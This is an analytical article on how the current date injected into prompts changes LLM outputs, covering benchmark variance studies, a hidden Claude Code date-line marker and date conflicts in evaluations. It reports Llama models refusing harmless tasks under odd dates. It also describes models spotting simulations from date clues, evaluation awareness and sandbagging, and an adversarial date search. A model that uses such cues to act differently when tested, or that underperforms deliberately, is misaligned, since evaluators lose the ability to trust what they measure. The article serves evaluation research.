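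The three reports show that the problem occurred, but not how often. A date without a weekday might not have prevented it, because models also make mistakes when they work out the weekday from a date. In *fix: inject date/time context into all agent prompts*, glifocat (2026) proposed adding the date, time and weekday to every prompt of another agent program, NanoClaw, because models could not reliably calculate the weekday. One user in the Gemini thread had seen the same weekday errors after giving several Gemini models a list of dates from the current year. Removing OpenClaw's old line took away both the weekday and the date needed to calculate it.

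Other programs leave the date out too. When a user of the code editor Cursor complained that its agent did not know what day it was, a reply in *Agent doesn't know what day it is* said this was expected because the agent's prompt did not include the date. As a workaround, the reply suggested a standing rule telling the agent to run the computer's `date` command before answering questions about time.

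In all these arrangements the date still reaches the model, but later in the input and often only on request. Two OpenClaw sessions on the same day no longer share an identical date line near the start. Instead, they share the day within a timestamp that otherwise differs from message to message.

### Wrong clocks and wrong time zones

A host clock that has been reset to 1970 gives an obviously wrong date, but smaller faults are harder to notice. A clock that is three minutes slow gives the right date for all but three minutes of the day. A clock with the right time but the wrong time zone gives the wrong date for several hours every day, yet the date may be right whenever someone checks it at noon.

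A configuration mistake can produce the wrong date, just as a faulty clock can. Some OpenClaw settings accept a time zone name, and the program uses UTC if it does not recognize the name. A typo in "America/Chicago" would therefore shift the date change by five or six hours without stopping the program. In Claude Code, the `CLAUDE_CODE_OVERRIDE_DATE` setting replaces the clock with a chosen date. If a developer sets it for a test and forgets to remove it, every later session on that machine gets the same old date. Similarly, programs that never set a date for Llama 3.1 get its fixed fallback date.

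These faults affect every session that depends on the same machine or configuration. That can mean a single laptop or, if an operator copies the configuration to a thousand servers, a whole service. The date could also move forward, back and forward again around midnight if a service writes it anew for each request and sends successive requests from one conversation to servers whose clocks differ by two minutes. After each change, the prompt would no longer match the text cached a moment before.

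### The altered date line of June 2026

Even sessions with the same date can receive different strings, as Claude Code users learned in the summer of 2026. The developer Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, examined version 2.1.196 of the program and found a function that altered the sentence containing the date. Steganography means hiding information inside something that looks ordinary. The ordinary version of the sentence was:

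```
Today's date is 2026-06-30.
```

The function first checked `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, a setting that makes Claude Code send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. Companies use it for internal gateways, and resellers use it to pass requests through their own servers. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's normal address, the function left the sentence unchanged.

For any other address, the function compared the host name with two hidden lists. One contained domains, many of them belonging to Chinese companies or to services that resell access to Claude. The other contained keywords associated with Chinese AI developers, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". The result determined which character appeared as the apostrophe in "Today's":

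| Host name | Unicode character | Size in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| In neither list | U+0027, the ordinary typewriter apostrophe | 1 byte |
| In the domain list only | U+2019 | 3 bytes |
| Contains a listed keyword only | U+02BC | 2 bytes |
| Matches both lists | U+02B9 | 2 bytes |

The function also read the computer's time zone and, if it was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes, as in 2026/06/30. With four possible apostrophes and two possible separators, a single date could appear in eight forms, enough to carry three bits of information. In many fonts the apostrophes look almost the same, so a person reading a log would probably miss the difference.

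A second analysis, *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026), confirmed the mechanism by comparing releases. Version 2.1.90 wrote a plain date line, while 2.1.91 contained the new function. The domain list had 147 entries. Running the logic for five combinations of address and time zone on the same day produced four different strings, because the two combinations with Anthropic's normal address gave the same one. The analysis captured no live traffic, so it did not show that the altered lines reached Anthropic, which would depend on whether the gateway in between passed the prompt on unchanged.

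According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user had exposed the feature first, and the release notes for version 2.1.91, which came out on 2 April 2026, did not mention it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the feature on X. He called it an experiment, launched in March, to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and to protect against distillation, which here means training a competing model on Claude's output. He said that stronger measures had since replaced it and that the next day's release would remove it. A week later, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed the code but had not published a detailed account.

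Most Claude Code users probably never received an altered line, because they used Anthropic's normal address. Even users in Shanghai got the ordinary line if they used that address. The model received different characters on the same day only from users who had a listed gateway, or who had any other custom address and were in one of the two Chinese time zones. Neither analysis tested whether this changed the model's answers. If it did, the effect would have fallen mainly on people in China or those who reached Claude through a listed gateway, and a test run through Anthropic's normal address would not have detected it.

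## How much answers change from one date to another

Many people first heard that a date might change a model's answers in December 2023, when ChatGPT users complained that the model had become lazy. Science Times (2023) reported that it told one user to fill in the remaining data himself. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November, so users looked for something else that had changed, and the date was an obvious candidate. The "winter break hypothesis" was that the model had learned from its training text that people put off work in December.

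### The winter-break test of 2023

Rob Lynch wrote two system prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and sent the same coding task 477 times with each. The replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5% (quoted in Willison, 2023). A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in four million such experiments.

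Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240. He also objected that the lengths did not follow a normal distribution, which the t-test assumes. He then used a more suitable test and again found no difference, according to van der Watt's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023). His objection to the t-test is fairly weak, since a t-test on two groups of 477 is still reliable when the data are quite skewed.

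The failed replication is stronger evidence. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the difference between the months were as large as he measured, 240 replies per month would have given a significant result about 96% of the time, or about 74% if 240 was the total. Press reports conflict on whether anyone else reproduced Lynch's result. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentioned an independent reproduction, while CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble doing so.

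Even a repeatable difference would not have shown that December makes a model lazy. Lynch compared two months on one task, so any other small change to the system prompt might have altered the length just as much. Testing the hypothesis would require all twelve months, several dates in each, and many tasks. Length is also a poor measure of effort, because a shorter program can be better. Lynch did not measure how often ChatGPT refused work or handed it back to users, which is what they had complained about.

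Observing ChatGPT itself could not settle the matter either. Nagpaul (2024) reported in February, in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, that OpenAI's chief executive considered the problem largely solved. If OpenAI had changed the model by then, nobody could observe whether the old one would have recovered by itself in spring.

### Nine models on every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, using every date of 2024. Each system prompt contained the line "Current date:" followed by one of those dates. They used a language model to check that no question depended on the current date.

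The table shows the reported gap between each model's best and worst dates of the year on each test. Gaps are in percentage points, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | Task | Average gap | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 2.30 | 1.38 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice graduate-level science | 3.80 | 2.43 | 6.06 |
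| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science | 1.46 | 0.33 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 7.75 | 3.03 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 4.81 | 1.83 | 7.32 |
| WMT | English-to-Czech translation | 1.88 | 0.58 | 2.84 |

The date also changed rankings. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next led gpt-oss 120B when the date was June 26, 2024, but trailed it when the date was June 27. Without a date, the two models' scores were 0.7 points apart, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. On the multiple-choice tests, every model's score without a date fell within the range of its scores with dates. Removing the date therefore makes a score repeatable but not noticeably better or worse.

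The gap between the best and worst dates grows with the number of dates tested, even if the typical effect of a date stays the same. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.1σ for two dates, 2.7σ for seven and 5.9σ for 366. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points and the gap across all 366 dates was 2.11 points. Two dates picked at random would typically differ by about 0.6 points. The gap across all dates is useful for assessing the risk of an unlucky test date, but it overstates the usual effect of changing the date.

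The models also seem to have answered fewer questions than the paper suggests. A score on n questions can move only in steps of 1/n. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K and mention no subsets, but many of their gaps fit much smaller sets:

- Seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285, or 0.35 points, to the precision reported. So are all nine gaps from a repeat with five worked examples in the prompt. MMLU has a small development set of exactly 285 questions, five for each of its 57 subjects.
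- Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, and 132 is a tenth of 1,319.
- Several ARC-Challenge gaps, such as 2.01 and 1.34 points, are impossible with all 1,172 questions.
- The HumanEval gaps and most of the GPQA gaps do fit the full sets, which have 164 and 198 questions.

With 14,042 questions, the possible scores would be so close together that 16 matches out of 18 would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance. However, six of the nine MMLU scores that the paper gives for runs without a date are impossible with 285 questions, so those runs may have used a different set. The most likely explanation is still that the runs with a date used subsets of the questions on MMLU, GSM8K and probably ARC-Challenge.

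With 285 questions, a gap of 2.11 points is six questions. If the date affects different questions more or less independently, the spread in scores shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about a seventh as large on the full MMLU.

### Long answers and step-by-step reasoning

The largest gaps are on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute them to the longer answers, since on the multiple-choice tests they read only the probability of the answer letter. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on MMLU (chain-of-thought prompting) also made its scores vary more from date to date, although they had expected this to steady the answers. Adding five worked examples to the ordinary multiple-choice prompts made little difference. The average gap fell from 2.52 to 2.27 points, but the gap grew for four of the nine models.

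The explanation is plausible, but the design exaggerates the effect for long answers. For these tasks, the researchers sampled at each model's default temperature with a fixed random seed, so every run used the same series of random numbers. Once one token differs, however, the remaining numbers apply to a different text, and the rest of the answer is in effect a new random draw. The gaps on GSM8K, HumanEval and translation, and those with chain-of-thought, therefore include variation that a new seed could also have caused. A comparison of many seeds on a single date would separate this variation from the effect of the date, but the paper has none.

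Zahran and colleagues used greedy decoding, which involves no sampling, and had six models write out their answers to both MMLU and GSM8K. For all six, the largest gap between two dates was smaller on GSM8K than on MMLU. Math problems are therefore not more sensitive to the date in general, and some of the difference that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found probably comes from sampling and from the smaller set of questions.

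### The date compared with other small changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also varied other parts of the set-up for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. They measured each effect by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average.

| What changed | Values tried | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Every date of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
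| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size (questions processed together) | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| Type of processor | 3 | 0.48% |

They conclude that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware. The evidence for this ranking is thin. At an average score of 67%, the difference between 0.78% and 0.61% is about a tenth of a percentage point, less than one question in 285. The estimates are also rough because they come from only three or eight values.

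Rewording the system prompt changed answers as much as changing the date did. The six versions tested ranged from an empty prompt to "You are a helpful assistant" and longer instructions. Changing a user location in the system prompt had an effect of similar size. Small changes to the system prompt generally seem to affect the model's answers.

### GPT-5.1 over one week

GPT-5.1 was the only large commercial model in the study. Its multiple-choice tests ran from December 3 to 9, 2025, with reasoning turned off. Scores varied most on GPQA, by up to 4 points.

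That gap is surprisingly large for seven dates, since the open models' average gap on GPQA over the whole year was 3.8 points. GPT-5.1 may be more sensitive to the date. But the researchers couldn't set the date themselves, so they couldn't retest December 3's date on December 9 to check that nothing else had changed. If OpenAI changed its servers or the hidden text between two days, the result would look exactly like a date effect. The matching scores from each day's two runs don't rule this out.

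### No date is good for every model or test

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked the multiple-choice results for dates with better scores than others, and for the low December scores that the winter-break hypothesis predicts. If some dates were better, a researcher could look for a good one.

The first check was for a trend over the year. The rank correlation between date and score is 1 if scores rise steadily from January to December and −1 if they fall steadily. Across the 27 combinations of model and test, the median was 0.02. Individual values ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, so a few combinations did drift, but in no common direction. A model that happens to do well with the tokens for one or two months could produce such a drift by accident, since each month supplies about thirty consecutive dates.

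A date that raised a model's score on one test was about as likely to lower its score on another as to raise it. The two scores were on the same side of their yearly averages for 51% of the dates, the same near-chance figure as for pairs of models. Even models from the same family, which read the date as the same tokens in the same template, did not agree more often than chance.

Knowing that Llama does well on MMLU when the date is July 3 would barely help predict how Llama does on GPQA, or Gemma on MMLU, with the same date. The results are strong evidence against a seasonal slump shared by all models. A weak shared effect could still have gone undetected, because each score also varies a lot in ways specific to that model and test.

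### Churn and net shift

An average score can hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers n items under two dates. With the second date, a items go from correct to incorrect and b items go from incorrect to correct. Then

churn = (a + b) / n

net shift = (b − a) / n

If ten items switch in each direction out of 100, churn is 20% and net shift is zero.

Zahran and colleagues measured both quantities for six open models on part of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Each of the 24 model-test pairs had 96 items and nine plausible dates (real dates from 2024 to 2026).

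The median churn between two dates was 6.6%, and the highest for any combination was 23.7%. The score moved by an average of 2.3 points in the median combination and 5.0 in the most affected one. For example, 20.5% of SmolLM3's items on HumanEval switched, but its score moved by only 3.5 points.

These figures are close to what chance would produce if each item that switches were equally likely to go either way. With k switches, the net change would average about √(2k/π) items in either direction. In a typical combination, about six of 96 items (6.6%) switch, which gives a net change of about two items, or 2.1 points. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, the formula gives 3.7 points, and Zahran and colleagues measured 2.3 and 3.5.

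The formula also shows that churn is harder to detect from the score on a larger test. With 14,000 items and the same 6.6% churn, the score would typically move by only 0.2 points, although more than 900 items had switched. This holds only if the switches are independent. If a date pushed most items the same way, the score would move as much on a large test as on a small one.

Churn is based on correctness, so it also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. On MMLU and GSM8K, the median combination changed its final answer on 1.4 times as many items as churn includes.

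### One day later, or a different batch size

Zahran and colleagues also tested three pairs of consecutive dates, such as February 10 and 11, 2025. The two prompts in each pair differed in exactly one token, but the median churn was 4.3%, and the final answers were not identical on a median of 62% of items.

The control kept the date fixed but processed 8 questions at a time instead of 32. This left the text unchanged and affected only the rounding in the model's arithmetic, yet the median churn was 4.2%. The table shows each model's average over the four tests, as a percentage of items.

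| Model | Different batch size | One day apart | Two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

For SmolLM3, Mistral and gpt-oss, changing the date affects answers about as much as rounding errors do. A plausible explanation is that many of these models' answers are nearly undecided, so almost any disturbance changes some of them and the date's meaning need not play a part. Researchers can keep the batch size, which affects rounding errors, fixed between tests, but the date changes by itself.

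Unlike the other models, the two Llama models had nearly twice as much churn between two plausible dates as between consecutive days, and more than when the batch size changed. Zahran and colleagues found a likely reason when they measured how far each date from 2024 to 2026 shifted each model's output probabilities from those under its baseline date. The month explained 41–63% of the variation in this shift for the Llama models, and the year explained most of it for Mistral. Consecutive dates usually have the same month and year.

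December dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output about twice as much as its median date did, and January dates five times as much. But these shifts were measured against July 14, and January is as far from July as a month can be, so the result may reflect the choice of baseline. Larger shifts also didn't reliably make answers worse. Of the six dates with the largest shifts, December 15, 2024 lowered the MMLU score the most, by 6.2 points, or six questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

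Adding those six dates to the original nine gives a rough worst case for plausible dates. Between the two most different dates, a median 12.0% of items switched and the score differed by 6.2 points. The largest difference was for gpt-oss on IFEval, which scored 49.0% under one date and 72.9% under another. The low score was under February 2, 2024, where 42 of 96 replies never reached a final answer, compared with 28 under the baseline date. Like the yearly gaps, these are extremes picked from many comparisons, and no plausible date caused a statistically significant loss against the baseline. Dates far outside this period can hurt the Llama models' performance much more.

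### What a judge model prefers

Tests such as IFEval only check whether an answer passes. To look for differences in quality, Zahran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same IFEval prompt under different dates. They didn't tell GPT-5.4 which answer belonged to which date. They had it compare each pair once in each order and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times.

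When both dates were plausible and the answers differed, the judge picked a winner in 61–73% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the answers. It picked no winner in any of the 12 control comparisons between identical answers. Its verdicts were not arbitrary, since it usually picked the answer that passed IFEval's own check when only one did.

A test that ranks models by a judge's verdicts could therefore give different results for many prompts if repeated on another day. Answers don't necessarily get worse overall, since the judge may prefer the answer from either date. Two answers sampled on the same date would also differ, and a judge might pick a winner just as often. The study didn't make that comparison, so its percentages show how much differences in wording matter to a judge, but not that the date produces unusually important ones.

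Every model's wording changed with the date. Between two plausible dates, answer length changed by an average of 5% for Mistral, 11–12% for Llama and Granite, and 27% for SmolLM3, counting increases and decreases alike. Lynch compared averages over many sampled replies, which vary less than single answers, but a 5% difference on one task no longer looks like good evidence that models write less in winter.

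### How one changed token leads to another answer

A new date usually changes the model's scores for the next token only slightly. Suppose that tokens A and B have the two highest scores, z_A and z_B. Their probabilities are related by

P(A) / P(B) = exp(z_A − z_B)

If token A has a probability of 42% and token B has 40%, their scores differ by about 0.05. If the probabilities are 95% and 3%, the scores differ by about 3.5. A date that shifts the difference by 0.1 in B's favor reverses the order in the first case, so greedy decoding picks B instead of A. The same shift makes no visible difference in the second case.

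Measurements of confidence support this account. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared MMLU answers that stayed the same throughout 2024 with answers that changed on at least one date. The average probability of Llama 3.1 8B's chosen answer was 84% when the answer was stable and 42% when it was not. For Llama 3.1 70B, the averages were 92% and 48%. For Gemma 3 4B, however, even the unstable answers averaged 89%. Gemma's probabilities are often extreme, so a high probability is not a reliable sign that its answer will stay the same when the date changes.

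A long answer involves many close choices between tokens. If a new date has a probability q of changing the choice at each token, an answer of t tokens stays identical with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. If q is 0.5%, a 200-token answer has a 63% chance of changing by at least one token. After the first change, the two answers can become increasingly different.

Most of these differences are harmless because the model reaches the same conclusion in other words, so most answers can change overnight while only about 4% switch between correct and incorrect. An answer switches if the new wording leads to a different conclusion, as in this example from Zahran and colleagues.

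An MMLU question asks for all zeros of x² + 1 in ℤ₂, a number system that contains only 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. Putting in x = 0 gives 1, so 0 is not a zero of the expression. Putting in x = 1 gives 1 + 1, which is 0, so the correct answer is 1, listed as option B. Zahran and colleagues gave the question to Llama 3.2 3B twice and changed only the day of the month in the system prompt:

| | 10 Feb 2025 | 12 Feb 2025 |
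|---|---|---|
| Value written for 1² + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Is it equal to zero? | No | Yes |
| Conclusion | There are no zeros | The only zero is 1 |
| Option chosen | A (wrong) | B (correct) |

In ordinary arithmetic, 1² + 1 is 2, so 2 and 0 are both likely continuations after the equals sign. Writing 2 is not yet a mistake, because the model could still note that 2 counts as 0 in this system. With the date of 10 February, it instead compared 2 with 0 and found them unequal, and its later steps followed from that. The published excerpts are shortened, so the two answers may have begun to differ earlier, but this is the line where the difference changes the result.

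## When the injected date contradicts other information

In the tests described so far, nothing else in the prompt contradicted the injected date. Real prompts often contain such contradictions, and the model has to answer from the conflicting information. A developer may state another date, a simulation may be set in another year, or a stated knowledge cutoff may make the injected date look impossible.

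### The provider's date and the developer's date

*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a test in which a developer sent four models the instruction "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06". OpenAI was injecting 12 February at the time. The developer asked each model to report the date, its confidence and anything confusing.

| Model | Date in the answer | Note on possible confusion |
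|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 February | No ambiguity |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 February | The developer's instruction conflicts with the system message |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 February | The system instruction defines the date |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 February | None |

GPT-5-mini's answer fits OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks system messages above developer messages. The model's stated reason was "I follow the system message". Willison had earlier found GPT-5's hidden prompt and presumed that it would take precedence over a developer's instructions.

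The same ranking applies to GPT-5.2, which gave the other date. The developer's wording may be part of the reason. A request to behave as though it were 6 February doesn't deny that it is 12 February, so a model can follow the request without disobeying the system message. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 may have received no date. A reply in the thread quotes hidden text, apparently from that model, that has no date line, though the quotation may be incomplete.

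The Gemini results are weak evidence of how models handle conflicting dates. Google's API apparently adds no date of its own, so the developer's date would have been the only one those models had. The results also come from one user's test, with one wording and one reported answer per model.

A forum report from August 2026, *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, compares how OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna answered the same request with and without the company's web search tool. The developer's message gave the local date and time in Bogotá, five hours behind UTC, as Thursday, 13 August, 10:39 p.m. The model answered Thursday without the tool and Friday, 14 August, with it attached, although it never ran a search.

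Attaching the tool raised the input from 61 tokens to 4,497. When the developer asked whether the context contained another date, the model quoted a sentence the developer hadn't written, which gave Friday's date. Both dates were correct because it was already Friday in UTC, but the sentence didn't include a time zone, which would have let the model reconcile them.

The developer marked the local date as authoritative, repeated it after the user's message, added the UTC offset and set the user's time zone in the search tool. The model still answered Friday. In the developer's live product, the error put the next day's date into plan titles and reminder confirmations.

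The report attributes this to the higher authority of OpenAI's text, which is plausible, but authority alone may not explain the difference. OpenAI had already told developers that GPT-5.5 receives the UTC date without any tool. If gpt-5.6-luna does too, it ignored that date in the first request and followed the tool's date in the second.

### A simulation with the wrong date

Andon Labs tests agents in long simulations, such as running a vending-machine business. It sets the simulations in the future so that it can run the same test on later models. In September 2025, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* what happened when the date OpenAI injected differed from the simulated date. In one run, the simulated date was 10 August 2026 and the injected date was 17 September 2025. GPT-5-mini's reasoning mentioned the conflict and the option of asking the user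 whether to simulate a start in August.

In another excerpt from its reasoning, the model calls the simulation "simplified" because suppliers accept payment details by email and deliver to storage. It also mentions a daily fee of $2 that "the simulation will automatically deduct". Petersson interprets this as the model starting to question the rest of the simulation after the date had revealed that it was one.

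The first excerpt is good evidence that the date was a clue, because the reasoning cites it. The second is weaker, since a business with such simple suppliers might look artificial whatever the date. Andon Labs published excerpts without a count of affected runs or a comparison with runs in which the dates agreed.

Evaluation awareness is the name for what worried the company: a model treats an interaction as a test and not as a genuine task. It weakens a test if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r₀ when nothing suggests a test and r₁ when it has recognized one, and that it recognizes a share a of test runs. The test then measures

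a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If r₀ is 10%, r₁ is 2% and a is 60%, the measured rate is 5.2%, about half the rate in ordinary use. Capability scores can also be too low. Petersson mentions sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

The UK's AI Security Institute separates two sources of this awareness in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). One is the task, which may be so dangerous or unusual that nobody would plausibly give it to a current model. The other is the environment, such as unrealistic tool results. A conflicting date is part of the environment, so a tester could in principle remove it, but awareness that comes from the task may be unavoidable.

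How often models show such awareness depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used a judge model to look for it in the written reasoning of 15 models. For 11 of them, the judge found it less than 5% of the time in all four conditions. A simulation with two conflicting dates could easily produce a higher rate. The judge also misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

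A commenter suggested that Andon Labs replace the simulated date with the real one before each run. The company had considered this but wanted later models to receive the same test. OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a different method, in which a new model writes the next reply in recent real conversations. This avoids an invented world, but each conversation still took place on a particular day. If software updated the date line before the replay, the new date would conflict with the conversation, though on a smaller scale.

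In the comments on Petersson's post, an apparent OpenAI employee asked whether an API setting to override the date would solve the problem. Petersson welcomed the idea. The employee promised to consider it seriously but worried that dozens of small options would make the API confusing. After a reminder, the employee replied that the API team mostly favored the setting but had higher priorities.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have added a documented override since. The web search report still requested one in August 2026, and the mid-October entries in OpenAI's API changelog introduce other features but no date setting. Developers who need a fixed date in a test still have to work around the date OpenAI injects.

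### Searching for the most harmful date

A knowledge cutoff gives the model another reason to reject a date. The Llama templates state a cutoff of December 2023, so a current date in 1963 would fall 60 years before the model's training data ends. Zahran and colleagues looked at plausible dates and also searched for the worst date in any year.

They allowed every day from 01 to 31, every month and every year from 0000 to 9999. That makes 31 × 12 × 10,000, or about 3.7 million strings, including impossible dates such as 31 February. Instead of looking for wrong answers, the search looked for the date d that most changed the model's output on harmless prompts, as measured by

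Σₜ wₜ KL(Pₜ(d₀) ‖ Pₜ(d))

Pₜ(d) is the probability distribution for the reply's token at position t under date d, and d₀ is the baseline date. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. The weights wₜ shrink with each token, so changes at the start of a reply count most.

Computing this for every date would have taken too long. The researchers used the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each date, then computed the exact value for the 512 most promising ones, and repeated this for 50 steps. The method comes from research on strings that make models break their safety rules. It can miss the worst date, so the largest possible loss may be greater than any it found.

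They searched on 32 prompts for each combination of model and test, and measured the damage on 96 others. Of the dates the search visited, they kept two. One was the date that lowered the score most on a further 32 prompts. The other was the date that changed the output most, chosen without regard to the score. Five losses remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, all of them in Llama models:

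| Model | Test | Date | Correct at baseline, of 96 | Correct on the searched date | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 17 Jan 3846 | 68 | 33 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 84 | 57 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 28 Sep 1963 | 65 | 45 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 1 Jul 1963 | 65 | 47 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 25 Feb 1941 | 67 | 49 | 18.8 |

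The largest loss came with a date in the year 3846. The researchers had picked that date without looking at scores, so selection for bad results can't explain the loss.

None of the other four models had a statistically significant loss. The largest loss was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval with the date set to 31 December 2016, mostly because more replies got stuck in a loop and never reached a final answer. On dates chosen without looking at scores, these models scored above baseline in 10 of 16 cases and below it in five. Each test had 96 items, so losses of a few points could have gone undetected.

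Dates that significantly lower scores are unlikely to turn up by accident. Random dates from other centuries lowered scores by at most 10.4 points, and none of those losses was significant. 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a faulty clock might supply, lowered scores no more than random dates did.

### Refusals and the cutoff line

Most of the lost points came from refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, a search for typical refusal phrases flagged 33 of the 36 answers that went from right to wrong when the injected date was in 3846, and 21 of the 29 that did so when it was in 1342. One reply included the words "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846".

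Zahran and colleagues read all 41 answers that went from right to wrong when Llama 3.2 3B took MMLU and IFEval under the dates chosen without regard to scores:

- 25 were refusals.
- 10 were ordinary wrong answers.
- 6 began with remarks about the date that broke one of the prompt's rules. One prompt banned commas, for example, and the model put commas in its comment that July 1, 1963 was not a valid date.

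Only six of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Most were generic, such as "I can't help with that." An operator who read one of these in a log would have no reason to suspect the date.

The model still had most of the knowledge it needed. Under the 1941 date, its MMLU score dropped by 18.8 points when it wrote out its answers, but by 5.2 points when the researchers skipped the written reply and compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

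To see whether the cutoff line was responsible, they changed or deleted it in Llama 3.2 3B's prompt and repeated the tests:

| Cutoff line | MMLU loss, 25 Feb 1941 | IFEval loss, 28 Sep 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Changed to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Changed to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

If the model refused simply because the date came before its cutoff, the 1900 cutoff should remove the loss, which it roughly did, and the 3000 cutoff should leave all of it. But the 3000 cutoff removed 61% of the loss on MMLU and 40% on IFEval. A cutoff a thousand years from now is strange and may have had effects of its own. With only 96 items per test, the exact percentages are uncertain.

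Other results are evidence against a simple rule based on whether the date comes before or after the cutoff. The date that hurt Llama 3.1 8B most was long after its cutoff. The other four models' templates also print a cutoff but don't cause refusals of this kind, even though SmolLM3's wording is almost the same as Llama's.

The year alone does not explain the loss either. With the date set to 14 July 1342, Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score was the same as at baseline, and with 14 July 3846 its MMLU score was a point higher. For this model, the loss depended on the exact combination of day, month and year. Llama 3.2 3B was more regular on IFEval, where it lost 5 to 21 points across the years tested between 1800 and 1990 and recovered by 2000. On MMLU, though, it lost 19.8 points with 1 July 1963 and only 5.2 with 14 July 1963. The cutoff line affects how much Llama 3.2 3B loses, but it remains unexplained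 why certain dates trigger refusals and neighboring dates do not.

### Models that reject the correct date

A model can also reject a correct date if its training data ended a year or more earlier. On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 the date during early access, but the model kept responding that it was still 2024. It called the news articles he showed it AI-generated fakes, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Karpathy then noticed that Google Search was off, and the model accepted the date once he turned it on. He had given the date in conversation, so the case doesn't show how Gemini 3 would have treated a date in its system prompt.

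*Gemini's hypothetical present*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a case in which the prompt did contain the date. The post quotes Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning on a question about the US vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The reasoning described search results on the subject as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing the model. It used the prompt's current time, 12 February 2026, as further evidence for this. The reasoning for another answer included the possibility that the system clock was wrong.

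The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so most of the harm was wasted reasoning. For testers, though, this case complicates the lesson from Andon Labs, where the injected date revealed a simulation because it contradicted the simulated date. This time the model took the date as a sign of a test even though it was correct and consistent with the search results.

Gemini 2.5 had similar trouble. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a user quotes the model's review of a document. The review gave the correct date, 3 April 2025, but treated fires in January 2025 as future events and criticized the document for describing them as past. Van Adrichem and colleagues' smaller models had shown the same gap between stating a year and using it.

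These anecdotes can't show whether Gemini has the problem more often than other models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* does acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. The guide advises developers to state that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session. A model trained on data through 2024 may treat true news from 2026 much like such a contradiction.

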